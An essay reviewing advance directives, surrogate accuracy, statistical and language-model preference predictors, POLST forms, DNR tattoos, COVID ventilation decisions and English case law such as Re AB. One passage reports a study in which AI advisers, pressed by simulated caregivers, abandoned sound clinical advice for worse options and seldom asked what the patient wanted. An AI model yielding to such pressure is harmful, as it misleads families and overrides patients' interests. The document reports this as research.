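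A patient's later view is not automatically the right one just because she has adapted. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study of eighteen women in a natural childbirth class, who before labour mostly wanted to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain, but after the birth they again preferred to do without anaesthesia next time. A midwife who relied on what they said beforehand would have predicted their wishes wrongly during labour but correctly afterwards. It isn't obvious which of these preferences a prediction should aim to match, and the same question arises for a patient who has lost capacity and seems content. Whether her earlier instructions still bind her is a separate dispute.

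Defenders of living wills can reply that the documents work better for some people than averages suggest. A woman who has refused blood transfusions for forty years on religious grounds is less likely to change her mind than someone who ticked a box in a lawyer's office. Her refusal is part of how she lives, so a new description of the treatment or a bad week is unlikely to change it. If people who write living wills tend to have settled refusals like hers, it matters less that other people's preferences are unstable.

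The evidence only partly supports this reply. Murali and colleagues cite a trial in which patients with no clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change their answer, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. Clear preferences seem to last longer than vague ones. But in another of their studies, patients who initially wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals, which is the opposite of what the reply predicts for refusals.

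A written directive is not a reliable sign of a settled view either. I.M. Matters (2012), a newsletter for American internists, describes a two-year study by the geriatrician Terri Fried and colleagues in which nearly half of the patients had inconsistent wishes about treatment. People whose health declined changed their minds more often, but many whose health stayed the same also changed theirs, and those with a directive were as inconsistent as those without one. A doctor judging whether a refusal is settled would learn more from how often and why the patient has repeated it than from her signature on a form.

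### Predicting from other people's choices

If surrogates are wrong a third of the time and living wills don't help them, a statistical model might do better. A *preference predictor* is a statistical or AI model that estimates which treatment a patient without capacity would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler proposed an early version, which they called a "population-based treatment indicator", in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea in 2014 under the name "patient preference predictor".

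The basic version uses surveys in which researchers ask many people what they would want in various medical situations and record facts about each person, such as age, sex and religion. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation into the model. It then estimates how likely the patient is to want the treatment, based on what similar people said about similar situations.

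There is some evidence that statistical models can predict patients' choices more accurately than their surrogates can. Researchers found this when they followed elderly outpatients for two years and modeled their preferences, using four treatments and nine scenarios like those in the ADVANCE trial.

On the other hand, the Boston survey found that age, health and other demographic features could not usefully predict a person's specific preferences. The two findings are compatible if a model's accuracy depends mainly on the medical situation and hardly at all on the patient. The survey's outpatients refused treatment in 87 per cent of their answers about dementia with a terminal illness and 85 per cent of those about a persistent vegetative state, so a model could predict well in those cases with almost no information about the patient.

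It would do much worse where the outcome is uncertain. For a coma with some chance of recovery, the outpatients refused treatment in only 57 per cent of their answers, so a model that always predicted refusal would be wrong more than four times in ten. The woman with pneumonia is closer to this case than to the others. Her doctors don't need a computer to know that most people would refuse a ventilator if there were no hope, and they can't learn much from other people's answers when those answers are split.

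In *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020), McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues show how the method could mislead with an imaginary system called CareDecider, which patients appoint as their proxy. In their example, a car accident leaves a middle-aged woman in a coma with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. Her profile records that she is strongly religious, and 97 per cent of strongly religious users in the database want life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. Partly for that reason, CareDecider reports with 94 per cent confidence that she would want tube feeding for the rest of her life. McElfresh and colleagues warn that such a system could make decisions the patient never considered, and could be least reliable for groups missing from its data.

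### Predicting from a person's own words

In 2024, the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", or P4, a language model trained further on a patient's own writings. Unlike a survey-based model, it could in principle distinguish between two women of the same age and religion if one had spent years writing to friends about her dread of hospitals.

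Earp told Stacey Kusterbeck, in an interview for Relias Media, that the P4 was "still mostly theoretical" and that his group was working on a prototype and hoped to test its accuracy. Few people write about ventilators, so the P4 would have to infer a choice about life support from emails on other subjects. To do that, it needs a general account of how values lead to treatment choices, which would have to come from other people's data.

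Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested a simpler personal predictor in Singapore. They built ACPAgent on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, and asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train it as their proxy. Participants told it their preferences, then considered five scenarios about CPR. The first involved a treatable infection, and the last involved a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagreed. ACPAgent and the participants agreed on 86.7 per cent of the decisions, or 65 out of 75 if everyone answered all five.

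This is well above the usual figure for surrogates, but the comparison is unfair to them. Participants trained ACPAgent and answered the scenarios in the same workshop, so their preferences had no time to change. All the questions were about one treatment. The study didn't ask spouses to predict the same answers, or test a rule such as "CPR for the treatable infection, no CPR for the rest", which might have scored well too. The participants were mostly university graduates. The result shows that a language model can apply preferences that someone has just stated, which is much easier than predicting what a person who has been unconscious for a week would say now.

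Sim and colleagues focused more on what people would want such a system to do. Some participants saw it as a way to think through their wishes, or to defend those wishes against relatives. Others would let it act as a proxy if a human approved its decisions. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. For these people, the alternative to a predictor is a doctor who has never met them, rather than a spouse who is right 70 per cent of the time.

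If relatives can talk to a predictor, they may also be able to sway it. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested AI advisers, not predictors, on 450 cases about older adults, children and animals. In each conversation, a simulated caregiver could press for a clinically worse option. Over five rounds, this pressure raised the share of cases in which initially sound advice became inappropriate by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. In 112 matched cases about older people, the pressure had a similar effect whether it came from the patient or an adult child, and the models often did not ask what the patient wanted. A predictor with the same weakness would tell relatives what they hoped to hear and present it as the patient's view.

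### Why a correct prediction is not a decision

Even if these problems disappeared and a predictor were nearly always right, some ethicists would object that using it does not respect the patient's autonomy, because a correct prediction of her choice is not her choice. A polling company might predict a citizen's vote with near certainty, but it could not cast the vote for her. The predictor may also reach the right answer for reasons the patient would reject. The woman in the CareDecider example might well want tube feeding and still resent a system that chose it because of how other religious people had answered.

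The instability of preferences makes this objection stronger. If a patient's answer depends on the wording of the question and the day she answers, there may be no fact about what she would have chosen to predict. In that case, she would not have made up her mind until she decided. A model can estimate that 70 per cent of her likely answers are refusals, but somebody still has to choose whether to treat her.

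Supporters of predictors reply that a surrogate's guess is not the patient's decision either. Once a patient has lost capacity without leaving an instruction that applies, someone else must decide, and the only question is what information they should use. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong told Kusterbeck that nobody has to follow an AI's prediction blindly, and that surrogates and doctors could give it some weight. On this view, the prediction is evidence of the patient's wishes, like a letter or an old friend's account, and the surrogate remains responsible for the decision.

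Patients could also authorise the use of a predictor in advance, which would make it part of their own plan. Many seem willing to. In a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9 per cent said that if a car accident left them unable to decide, they would want a preference predictor to play a part in decisions about their treatment. But 15.2 per cent said they would not, which is a good reason to ask each patient rather than assume consent.

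This reply is convincing when the alternative is a surrogate's guess, but it does not justify using a predictor to overrule a living will that plainly applies. A refusal in a living will is both evidence of what the patient wants and a decision she made while she had the authority to make it. The ADVANCE trial tested only its value as evidence. If a man has refused dialysis in clear terms, and the situation he described has arisen, his doctors can follow his refusal even if his wife could not have predicted it.

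McElfresh and colleagues describe a second imaginary system, PrefList, that avoids most of the objection by using the model earlier. PrefList predicts which questions matter most to a person and asks them while she still has capacity. In their example, a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission says that his preferences would not change if he had a year to live, so the system asks whether they would change if he had a month. The doctors later see only his answers, not the model's estimate. A biased model could still choose unhelpful questions, but the patient would make the decisions himself. Eleven years ago, such a system might have asked the woman with pneumonia whether she would accept a ventilator for a week if her doctors could not say how well she would recover.

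## Directives in emergencies

Even a directive that covers the emergency is useless if staff cannot find it in time. They may have a few minutes to locate it, read it and decide whether it applies, and most of them have never met the patient. In the study of 182 hospital patients with living wills, only about a quarter of the charts recorded the wills accurately. Many living wills never reach a hospital. Fagerlin and Schneider write that lawyers draw up about half of all living wills, and that 62 per cent of patients do not give theirs to their doctor.

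Danis, Southerland and colleagues (1991), in *A prospective study of advance directives for life-sustaining care*, tried to make it easy to transfer directives from a nursing home to the hospital. They wrote down the treatment preferences of 126 residents of a North Carolina nursing home, and those of relatives on behalf of 49 others, and asked each person to sign the statement. They put one copy in the patient's chart and another in a sealed envelope at the front, stamped in red with an instruction to send it to the hospital with the patient. Over two years, the directive reached the hospital record in 25 of 71 hospitalisations (35 per cent). Nurses blamed staff turnover, which left many of them unfamiliar with the document.

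### Electronic records and registries

When Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed the research in 2007, nobody knew whether electronic records would make directives easier to reach. Hospitals have since adopted them widely, but The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Capturing End-of-Life Preferences in Electronic Health Records* (2016) found that the records had no standard place for a patient's end-of-life wishes. A doctor might have to search several tabs without knowing whether there was anything to find. Beth Bedell, a Minnesotan with an inoperable brain tumour, had a directive that included a do-not-resuscitate order. Emergency room staff could not find her documents and gave her treatment she had specifically tried to avoid.

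Lakin, Isaacs and colleagues surveyed 70 emergency physicians for *Emergency Physicians' Experience with Advance Care Planning Documentation* (2016) and described the documents in electronic records as "useful, needed, and elusive". At least half of older adults say they have completed a planning document, but researchers have found one in the electronic record only 4 to 13 per cent of the time.

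Nursing-home patients often reach the emergency department without information about advance directives, even though staff could send the papers with them. Wall, Hiestand and Caterino (2015), in *Epidemiology of Advance Directives in Extended Care Facility Patients*, found do-not-resuscitate orders for 16.4 per cent of 754 patients who came to an emergency department from care facilities. They cite a national survey that implies a rate of about 37 per cent among nursing-home residents. Some of the gap probably reflects the age of the sample, because half of these patients were 66 or younger. But Wall and colleagues also cite a finding that 46.4 per cent of transfers arrived with no information about directives.

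Several American states run online registries where patients can upload their directives. KFF Health News' *Electronic Records Offer A Chance To Ensure Patients' End-Of-Life Plans Aren't Lost* describes their limits. North Carolina charges patients ten dollars, which may deter some. A state registry is little help to someone who sees one doctor in New Jersey and another in New York. A doctor already struggling with one slow system may also not search a second.

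Hospitals can record more advance care planning in patients' health records. Wong and Dowling (2025), in *Advance care planning interventions increase electronic health record documentation*, summarise a randomised trial that achieved this for seriously ill patients through mailed materials, automated prompts, clinician training and help from a navigator. The patients used emergency departments, hospitals and intensive care as much as before. There is still little evidence that emergency staff can reliably find a directive when they need one.

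### Reading a living will as a refusal of resuscitation

Care does not always follow a directive, even when the directive is in the patient's record. In Danis and colleagues' study, care matched the written preferences in 72 of 96 deaths and hospitalisations, and matched them less often when the directive was in the record than when it was missing. In 18 of the 24 mismatches, patients received less treatment than they had asked for, usually because nobody took them to hospital or attempted CPR.

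The emergency physician Ferdinando Mirarchi suspected that staff were reading living wills as refusals of treatment. A patient's *code status* is whether staff should try to restart her heart if it stops. "Full code" means they should, and "DNR" (do not resuscitate) means they should not. A standard living will takes effect only if the patient is dying or permanently unconscious, so she is full code until then.

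In *TRIAD II*, Mirarchi, Kalantzis and Hunter (2009) surveyed 150 ambulance staff at a regional training event, and 127 completed the survey. After reading a living will, 90 per cent classed the patient as DNR, and 92 per cent understood DNR to mean comfort care or end-of-life care. The researchers then described patients who needed life-saving treatment. In one case, 15 per cent would have inserted a breathing tube. The figure rose to 56 per cent when the researchers added the words "full code" to the same living will.

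Doctors did little better. For *TRIAD III* (2012), Mirarchi, Costello and colleagues surveyed 768 faculty and trainee physicians in 34 states about a fictitious living will. Only 22 per cent correctly gave the patient's status as full code. The other 78 per cent chose DNR, the only other answer offered.

These surveys probably overstate how often the mistake harms patients. Respondents had only a form and two boxes to tick, with no patient to examine or relative to ask, and the trainees and ambulance staff may have thought the question was about what the directive's author would like. Still, the effect of adding two words to the form is hard to explain unless many respondents had misread the original.

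Mirarchi also found that staff misread genuine DNR orders as covering other treatments. He told Relias Media, in *Emergency providers often lack consensus on what patients intend*, that they take them to mean "do not treat" or "do not operate". A DNR order applies once the heart or breathing has stopped. In an interview with EP Monthly, *Living Wills Versus the Will to Live*, he agreed that using a ventilator to revive a patient who has stopped breathing is different from using one to prevent that. Someone might reasonably refuse the first, which often fails and can leave brain damage, and want the second.

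*TRIAD VIII* (2017) tested whether a video message from the patient would help. Doctors were given nine scenarios with a living will or a medical order form, and some doctors also saw the video. Without it, they reached no consensus in most of the scenarios. With it, their answers about code status changed significantly in seven of the nine, by between 9 and 62 per cent, and they reached consensus in four. A video lets the patient explain when she would want treatment, but she records it in advance, so it won't include answers to questions she did not think of.

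### Two men with similar tattoos

In 2017, a 70-year-old man arrived unconscious at Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami with no identification, a high blood alcohol level and falling blood pressure. A tattoo across his chest read "Do Not Resuscitate", with "Not" underlined and what looked like his signature beneath it. His doctors had almost nothing else to go on. One of them, Gregory Holt, recalled in Claims Journal's *Did ‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Reflect Patient’s True Wish?* (2017), "If we didn’t do something soon we were going to lose him."

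Holt, Sarmento and colleagues described the case in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *An Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo* (2017). They first decided to try to save the patient, on the principle of not choosing an irreversible path while uncertain, according to ECRI (2017), an American patient-safety organisation. They gave him antibiotics, fluids and drugs to raise his blood pressure, and asked for an ethics consultation. The ethics consultants advised them to honour the tattoo. According to Gizmodo, the consultants thought it most reasonable to infer that the tattoo expressed an authentic preference, and that what seemed like caution could also be insisting on formality.

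Social workers then found the man's official Florida DNR order, which agreed with the tattoo. His condition worsened overnight and he died without CPR.

The consultants had reached the right answer, but the same reasoning could have failed with another patient. In *DNR Tattoos: A Cautionary Tale* (2012), Cooper and Aronowitz described a 59-year-old man who came into hospital for a leg amputation with "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest. He was awake, so they asked him about it, and he said he wanted resuscitation. He had got the tattoo years earlier because he lost a drunken poker bet. They suggested having it removed, but he did not think anyone would take it seriously.

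The meaning of both tattoos was clear, but the words could not show whether the man meant them when he got the tattoo, whether he still did, or whether he knew what resuscitation involved. The Miami doctors had slightly better clues, since a signature and an underlined word suggest more deliberation than three initials. But even a signed tattoo could be a joke, and a man who had been sincere could change his mind and keep the tattoo because removing it is painful and expensive. Information from elsewhere distinguished the two cases, since one man could explain himself and the other had a form signed by a doctor.

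The Miami tattoo also did not make clear which treatments the patient was refusing. Taken literally, it applied only if his heart or breathing stopped, so doctors could give antibiotics and fluids without violating it. It did not settle whether he would have accepted a ventilator for failing lungs while his heart was still beating. The official order was more useful here because it listed the measures to withhold, including a breathing tube if his heart or breathing stopped.

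Starting treatment first was a sensible response to this uncertainty because the doctors could stop later, and it left time to look for the order. But this approach works only if somebody does look, and if the treatment itself isn't what the patient most wanted to avoid.

### COVID-19 and refusals of a ventilator

In 2020, COVID-19 meant that many people at once might need temporary ventilation, probably including some who had refused ventilators with only permanent dependence in mind. Doctors used ventilators to keep patients alive for days or weeks to give their lungs time to recover, but could not tell in advance which patients' lungs would recover.

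One resident in Danis and colleagues' study had refused artificial ventilation in a directive, but doctors briefly ventilated the resident for reversible respiratory failure that developed during treatment for a seizure. Danis and colleagues counted this as care inconsistent with the directive, but suggested that in four cases, including ones like this, the written preference may have been too restrictive to allow substantially beneficial treatment.

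Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors did not know how likely patients on ventilators were to survive. In *Presenting Characteristics, Comorbidities, and Outcomes Among 5700 Patients* (2020), Richardson, Hirsch and colleagues reported on patients admitted to hospitals around New York City that spring. Of the 320 ventilated patients who had died or gone home, 282 had died, or 88 per cent. This figure left out another 831 ventilated patients who were still in hospital, and patients who die quickly enter such figures before those who recover slowly. Many people nevertheless took it as the death rate on a ventilator. Lim, Subramaniam and colleagues later pooled 69 studies in *Case Fatality Rates for Patients with COVID-19 Requiring Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2021) and found a death rate of 45 per cent overall and 84 per cent for patients over 80.

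These figures matter for any directive with a condition such as "no reasonable hope of recovery". A doctor who believed the 88 per cent figure in April 2020 might have decided that a patient of 60 met the condition. A better-informed doctor a year later would probably have decided that the patient did not, even if the patient's wishes and wording were the same. The two doctors might well have agreed about a patient of 85.

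In *The Importance of Addressing Advance Care Planning and Decisions About Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders During Novel Coronavirus 2019* (2020), the clinicians Curtis, Kross and Stapleton urged doctors to discuss goals of care with older and chronically ill patients before they caught COVID-19, so that those who did not want intensive care would not receive it by default. Some people recorded their wishes without being asked. Judith Graham of Kaiser Health News reported in May 2020 that Minna Buck, a 91-year-old in Denver, had followed the news about the disease and written "No intubation" on her form. Her refusal is easy to apply to COVID-19 because she wrote it with the disease in mind, whereas the same words written in 2010 would be much weaker evidence of what she wanted.

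When the patient can no longer explain an older refusal, doctors can propose a *time-limited trial*. They start the treatment, agree with the family on what improvement to look for and by when, and stop if it does not come. Chang, Neville and colleagues (2021) trained staff in three Los Angeles intensive care units to use such trials. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days, and the share of patients who died in hospital stayed at about 58 per cent. The study compared patients before and after the training, so other changes in the units may have contributed.

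A trial suits a patient who feared permanent dependence on a machine, but not one who objected to the tube itself or to spending her last days sedated among strangers. The latter was a realistic prospect in 2020, when many hospitals barred visitors. A patient with either objection who dies on the ventilator after ten days has had the death she tried to refuse. Doctors therefore need to ask the family why the patient wrote the refusal before they suggest a trial. The page written by the woman with pneumonia mentions hope of recovery, so a trial fits its wording fairly well.

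It is not known how many patients with COVID-19 had an older refusal of ventilation, or how doctors handled those refusals. The death rates show how uncertain the decision was, but not how often it was wrong.

### How POLST works

A DNR order avoids most problems of interpretation because it is an instruction from a doctor to other staff. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Poorly Advanced Directives*, properly written orders prevent resuscitation attempts in more than 97 per cent of hospital patients who have them. But hospitals designed these orders for a single stay, and they lapse when the patient goes home or moves to another institution. Ambulance crews may not accept a living will in place of a DNR order. *Do not resuscitate (DNR) emergency medical services (EMS) protocol variation* (2025) describes significant differences between American states and cities in which documents their crews may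 follow.

Clinicians in Oregon developed POLST, originally short for Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment, in the 1990s to give seriously ill patients an order that would travel with them. It works as follows:

1. A clinician talks with a patient who is seriously ill or very frail about her condition, her likely future and what she wants from treatment. If she lacks capacity, the clinician talks with her surrogate.
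2. They record whether staff should attempt CPR if she has no pulse and is not breathing.
3. They separately record how much treatment she should have if she is still alive but in trouble. The usual choices are comfort measures only, limited treatment (such as antibiotics and fluids, but generally no intensive care) and full treatment.
4. The clinician signs the form, and in most states the patient or surrogate signs too. It is then a medical order that applies at once.
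5. The form goes with the patient, and in some states a copy goes to a registry. Clinicians should review it when she changes institution, her health changes or she changes her mind.

Steps 2 and 3 remove one of the confusions that Mirarchi found. A patient can refuse CPR and still choose full treatment, so an ambulance crew would help her breathe but not restart her heart. California's form also has a box for a trial period of full treatment. The signature in step 4 removes the timing problem that made so many SUPPORT directives irrelevant, because the order applies without anyone having to declare the patient hopelessly ill.

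POLST can do this because it covers a shorter period than a living will. The patient already has the illness and can ask about the treatments it is likely to require. The form is not meant for a healthy person of 50, who has no such illness.

The form's design does not guarantee that it will be filled out clearly. *Decisions by Default* (2018) examined incomplete and contradictory forms that patients brought to emergency care in New York, where the form is called MOLST. If a clinician leaves a section blank, the usual rule is to give full treatment, so a blank section can have the same effect as choosing full treatment.

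### Whether staff follow POLST orders

The most favourable evidence comes from Oregon, which has a registry that emergency staff can consult. Advisory Board's *Why advance directives get ignored* (2014) reports a study of 58,000 residents who died in 2010 and 2011. Only 6 per cent of those whose forms specified comfort measures died in a hospital, compared with 44 per cent of those who had chosen full treatment. The forms don't account for all of this large difference, because patients who choose comfort measures often also arrange hospice care at home, and their families may be less likely to call an ambulance.

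In *Association of Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment With ICU Admission Among Patients Hospitalized Near the End of Life* (2020), Lee, Brumback and colleagues studied 1,818 chronically ill patients with POLST forms who died between 2010 and 2017, within six months of a stay at one of two hospitals in Washington state.

| Treatment ordered on the form | Patients | Admitted to intensive care |
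|---|---|---|
| Comfort measures only | 401 | 31% |
| Limited treatment | 761 | 46% |
| Full treatment | 656 | 62% |

Among the patients whose forms limited treatment, 38 per cent received intensive care that potentially conflicted with their orders.

In POLST's defense, the admission rate falls steadily as orders get stricter. After adjustment for other differences, patients with comfort-only orders were about half as likely to enter intensive care as those with full-treatment orders. Some of the conflicts may also have been legitimate. A patient with capacity can change her mind in the ambulance, and her new decision replaces the form. A doctor may also admit a patient to intensive care for an hour while staff look for the form or try to reach her daughter.

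This reply is reasonable, but hospital records rarely show which explanation is true. Like Silveira and colleagues' survey, the study also leaves out patients who recovered after intensive care they had refused, whether they were glad or angry about the treatment.

In *The Problems With POLST* (2016), Moore, Rubin and Halpern had made the more basic objection that there was too little good evidence that the forms recorded what patients wanted. Later research gave this worry some support. Hickman, Torke and colleagues (2021) interviewed nursing-home residents in Indiana, or their surrogates, and compared their current preferences with the residents' POLST forms. Fewer than half of the forms matched on every order. Because preferences often fluctuate, many of the forms that did not match may have been accurate when they were signed. Emergency treatment that followed such a form exactly would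 count as a success in a study like Lee and colleagues', even if the patient now wanted something else.

Lee and colleagues also found that patients with cancer were less likely than others to receive intensive care that conflicted with their orders, while patients admitted with a traumatic injury were considerably more likely to. A woman with failing lungs and her doctor can plan for when she can't breathe, but they are unlikely to discuss what should happen if a car hits her. Her form still applies after the accident because it is a standing medical order with no exception for injuries. The trauma team may treat her anyway because they haven't seen the form, or because they doubt she meant it to cover a broken pelvis from which she could recover.

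## How courts decide whether a directive covers the situation

When a trauma team doubts that a patient meant her refusal to cover a car accident, the question is legal as well as medical. In England and Wales, sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* govern binding refusals in living wills, which the Act calls "advance decisions to refuse treatment". Anyone who can't settle the question at the bedside can take it to the Court of Protection, which makes decisions about people who lack capacity. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance decisions to refuse treatment*, few cases reach the court, because few people have made these refusals and families and doctors usually resolve disputes themselves. The case law therefore consists of a handful of judgments.

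### Existence, validity and applicability

In Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, a barrister's guide to the statute and the cases, the law comes down to three separate questions.

| Question | The refusal fails if |
|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The author was under 18, lacked capacity or acted under duress when making it |
| Is it valid? | The author withdrew it while she had capacity, later gave an attorney power over the same treatment, or did anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision |
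| Is it applicable? | She still has capacity, the treatment or circumstances are not the ones she specified, or circumstances have arisen that she did not anticipate and that would have affected her decision |

"Valid" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. A refusal that someone signed without capacity is not "invalid" in this sense, because legally there was never a refusal.

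A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must meet extra conditions. The author has to put it in writing, state that it applies even if her life is at risk, and sign it in front of a witness, who also signs. She may use everyday language and does not need a lawyer or a doctor.

If a refusal passes all three tests, it has the same force as if the patient had capacity and were refusing the treatment today. It then doesn't matter whether the treatment would be in her best interests, and her family cannot overrule her. Ruck Keene gives the example of Brenda Grant, whom a hospital fed by tube for 22 months against her directive. The hospital trust settled the family's claim for £45,000.

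The refusal written by the woman with pneumonia might not meet the formal requirements. Her page has to show that she understood her life could be at stake, and a witness must have signed it. A court might accept that a request not to be kept alive by machines shows this understanding clearly enough. Ruck Keene suggests something similar about a man who wrote that he did not want to be resuscitated. Without a witness's signature, the refusal would not be binding, though doctors would still have to consider what she wrote as evidence of her wishes.

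### Circumstances the author did not anticipate

Under section 25(4)(c), a refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which the author did not anticipate and which would have affected her decision if she had.

Without the second half of this test, every directive would fail, because no author foresees everything about the illness, the hospital or the state of medicine. Suppose a woman refuses chemotherapy because it made her sister sick, and doctors later develop a drug that rarely has this effect. She did not anticipate the drug, and it removes her reason for refusing, so her refusal probably lapses. If she had refused because she did not want to prolong her life at all, the drug would be just as unexpected but would not have changed her decision.

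The first half protects decisions the author has already thought through. Without it, a doctor could override a refusal by arguing that the patient would have changed their mind. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood "even if I die" has considered that she might die, so her doctors cannot treat the danger to her life as a new circumstance.

Whoever questions a refusal needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the unforeseen circumstance would have "affected" the decision, and the Act doesn't say by how much. An author who would still have refused a ventilator in most situations, but would have added an exception for a short illness, arguably meets the test.

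Doctors reach this question only if the directive's conditions have been met. The woman with pneumonia refused machines if she had "no reasonable hope of recovery". If she has reasonable hope, the circumstance she specified is absent, and her doctors can ventilate her without guessing what she might have thought. If she had refused ventilators outright, they would have to rely on section 25(4)(c) to ventilate her, and a sentence explaining her reasons would help them apply it more than a longer list of machines would.

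### Treatment while a court decides

Section 26(5) lets doctors give life-sustaining treatment, or prevent a serious deterioration, while someone seeks a court's decision on a disputed refusal. Rehnquist reasoned similarly in *Cruzan* that wrongly stopping treatment cannot be undone.

The rules on liability also favour treatment. A doctor who treats is liable only if she was satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal existed, while one who withholds treatment is protected if she reasonably believed such a refusal existed. Heywood (2014), in *Revisiting Advance Decision Making Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, argues that this difference encourages doctors to disregard refusals when they are unsure. Ruck Keene would limit the protection for treating, arguing that doctors can claim genuine doubt only if they have investigated it and can document what they did.

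### The living will of Carl Gardner

Carl Gardner, a 43-year-old Englishman, apparently signed a living will on 3 April 2024, with two friends as witnesses. He wrote that he might have throat cancer and wanted to make choices while he had capacity. He refused treatment to prolong his life, including resuscitation, ventilation, tube feeding and antibiotics for serious infections, if he had "bad brain damage" and was unlikely to recover enough to live "without full time care". He did not give the document to his family doctor.

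On the night of 4 May an ambulance took AB to hospital, severely short of breath because of a growth on his vocal cord. Early on 5 May he had a cardiac arrest, and his heart pumped no blood for five or six minutes. Intensive care kept him alive, but lack of oxygen had badly damaged his brain. In June doctors inserted a feeding tube into his stomach. The court later settled the meaning of his directive in *Re AB (ADRT: Validity and Applicability)* (Poole, 2025).

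Gardner's fiancée gave the hospital his living will on 28 August, nearly four months after his collapse, and said she had not known about it. In *Authenticity of a "Living Will"*, Kitzinger (2025), an academic who observes Court of Protection hearings, reports the explanation that the fiancée's lawyers prepared for court. The explanation was that Gardner had not wanted to worry her and that his witnesses had not realised how bad his injury was. One text message from the time of his collapse had even thanked God that there was no brain damage.

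At a meeting on 18 September, some relatives questioned whether the document was genuine. They were on bad terms with the fiancée, and the living will included a request that they be kept away from his bedside. They later said that the language was unlike his and that the document had the wrong pet name for his grandmother.

In late September or early October, hospital staff mistakenly recorded that Gardner had emerged from his *prolonged disorder of consciousness*, a condition in which a patient remains unconscious or barely aware for more than four weeks. National guidelines require consistent evidence of emergence, such as using at least two objects correctly on two consecutive assessments, or choosing correctly between two pictures six times out of six. Correct answers to simple yes-or-no questions also count as evidence. A hospital psychologist later explained that staff had counted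 Gardner's use of equipment when they helped him to move, although he did nothing else consistently and did not try to communicate.

The hospital trust relied on this supposed recovery when it told the court in February 2025 that withdrawing treatment would not be consistent with the living will, because Gardner had emerged and it might take two or three years to see how far he would progress. But Gardner's test was whether he was likely to manage without full-time care. A man can be awake and still need help with everything, so even a correct finding that he had emerged would not have settled that question.

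Nobody had yet asked a judge to decide the question. The fiancée had gone to court in November 2024, but mainly to restrict his family's visits. The living will's legal status became an issue only at a hearing in January 2025, and no party argued then that treatment should stop.

In May, Derick Wade, a specialist in neurological rehabilitation, examined the case for the court. He concluded that Gardner had never emerged and would always need full-time care. He explained that emergence from this kind of injury is unlikely after three months, with no realistic prospect of it after six. Gardner had passed the three-month mark before the hospital received his living will, and the six-month mark by early November.

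### How the judge read it

Mr Justice Poole read the living will as a whole, and not as if lawyers had drafted it. In one place Gardner had refused treatment if he had "no quality of life", a phrase that Wade found hard to interpret. Elsewhere he had linked quality of life to full-time care. Poole used the second description, which doctors could assess without judging whether Gardner's life was worth living.

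Another difficulty was the list at the end, where Gardner had set out five conditions: dementia, severe permanent disability, bad brain damage, multiple amputations, and being unlikely to regain "the ability to make these decisions for myself". He clearly did not mean that all five had to occur together. Poole decided that any one of the first four was enough, provided the fifth was also met, because "these decisions" referred back to the others. This reading also fitted Gardner's stress on staying in control, since he would want to decide for himself if he was likely to recover capacity.

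On this reading, Gardner's refusal could apply only once doctors were able to say that he was unlikely to recover. An emergency team with a copy of his directive on 5 May 2024 would have been right to restart his heart, even though he had listed resuscitation as a treatment he refused. Staff who treat a living will as a general refusal, as many of Mirarchi's respondents did, would have made the wrong decision. By June 2025 his prognosis was no longer uncertain, and Poole found that the circumstances Gardner had specified were present.

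No party relied on section 25(4)(c), but Poole considered it anyway. Gardner had probably not anticipated that doctors would treat him for more than a year before anyone decided what his refusal meant. But the test also requires that the unanticipated circumstances would have affected his decision, and Poole was certain that the delay "would only have reinforced his decision".

His ruling of 10 June settled whether the refusal was valid and applicable but left the allegation of forgery for a four-day hearing. The family dropped their claim of undue pressure before the hearing began and their claim of fraud on its first day, 30 June, so no judge tested either. The judge confirmed in *Re AB (Disclosure of Position Statements)* (Poole, 2025) that the refusal was binding and that tube feeding would stop once Gardner reached a hospice. Gardner died on 8 July.

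Poole used the case to give wider guidance. A person who makes a refusal should give a copy to their family doctor, and tell anyone else who holds a copy to produce it as soon as the person who made it loses capacity. Hospital staff should obtain the document itself rather than a description of it, and ask relatives or friends whether the patient has done anything to undo it. If doubt remains, the hospital should apply to the court promptly. Section 26(5) allows treatment in the meantime but does not justify delaying the application. Relatives who allege forgery or pressure must offer reasonable grounds.

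He also advised doctors and families to keep discussing the patient's best interests while the legal argument continues. They may agree that treatment should stop whatever the directive's legal status, or agree about resuscitation while still disagreeing about feeding. In Gardner's case, the trust had left disputes about directives for the clinician in charge, and then its medical director, to decide. The trust apologised to the court and changed its procedure.

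### Three directives that failed

Before the Act, judges decided these cases under the common law. In *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (2003), a young woman needed a blood transfusion to survive. Two years earlier, as a Jehovah's Witness, she had signed a detailed refusal of blood in any circumstances. Her father asked the court to allow the transfusion because she had since given up that faith and become engaged to a Muslim man. Mr Justice Munby agreed that doctors could treat her.

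Munby held that anyone relying on a refusal had to prove that it was still valid and applicable, and that a court should resolve doubt in favour of preserving life. Heywood thinks this is unfair to patients and asks what more the woman could have done, since she had written her refusal at length, in front of a witness, and had never withdrawn it. But the decision is easy to defend on its facts, because her refusal rested on a religious belief and there was good evidence that she had abandoned that belief while she still had capacity. Heywood's objection is stronger against the general rule, which would let a relative defeat a carefully written refusal by raising much weaker doubts.

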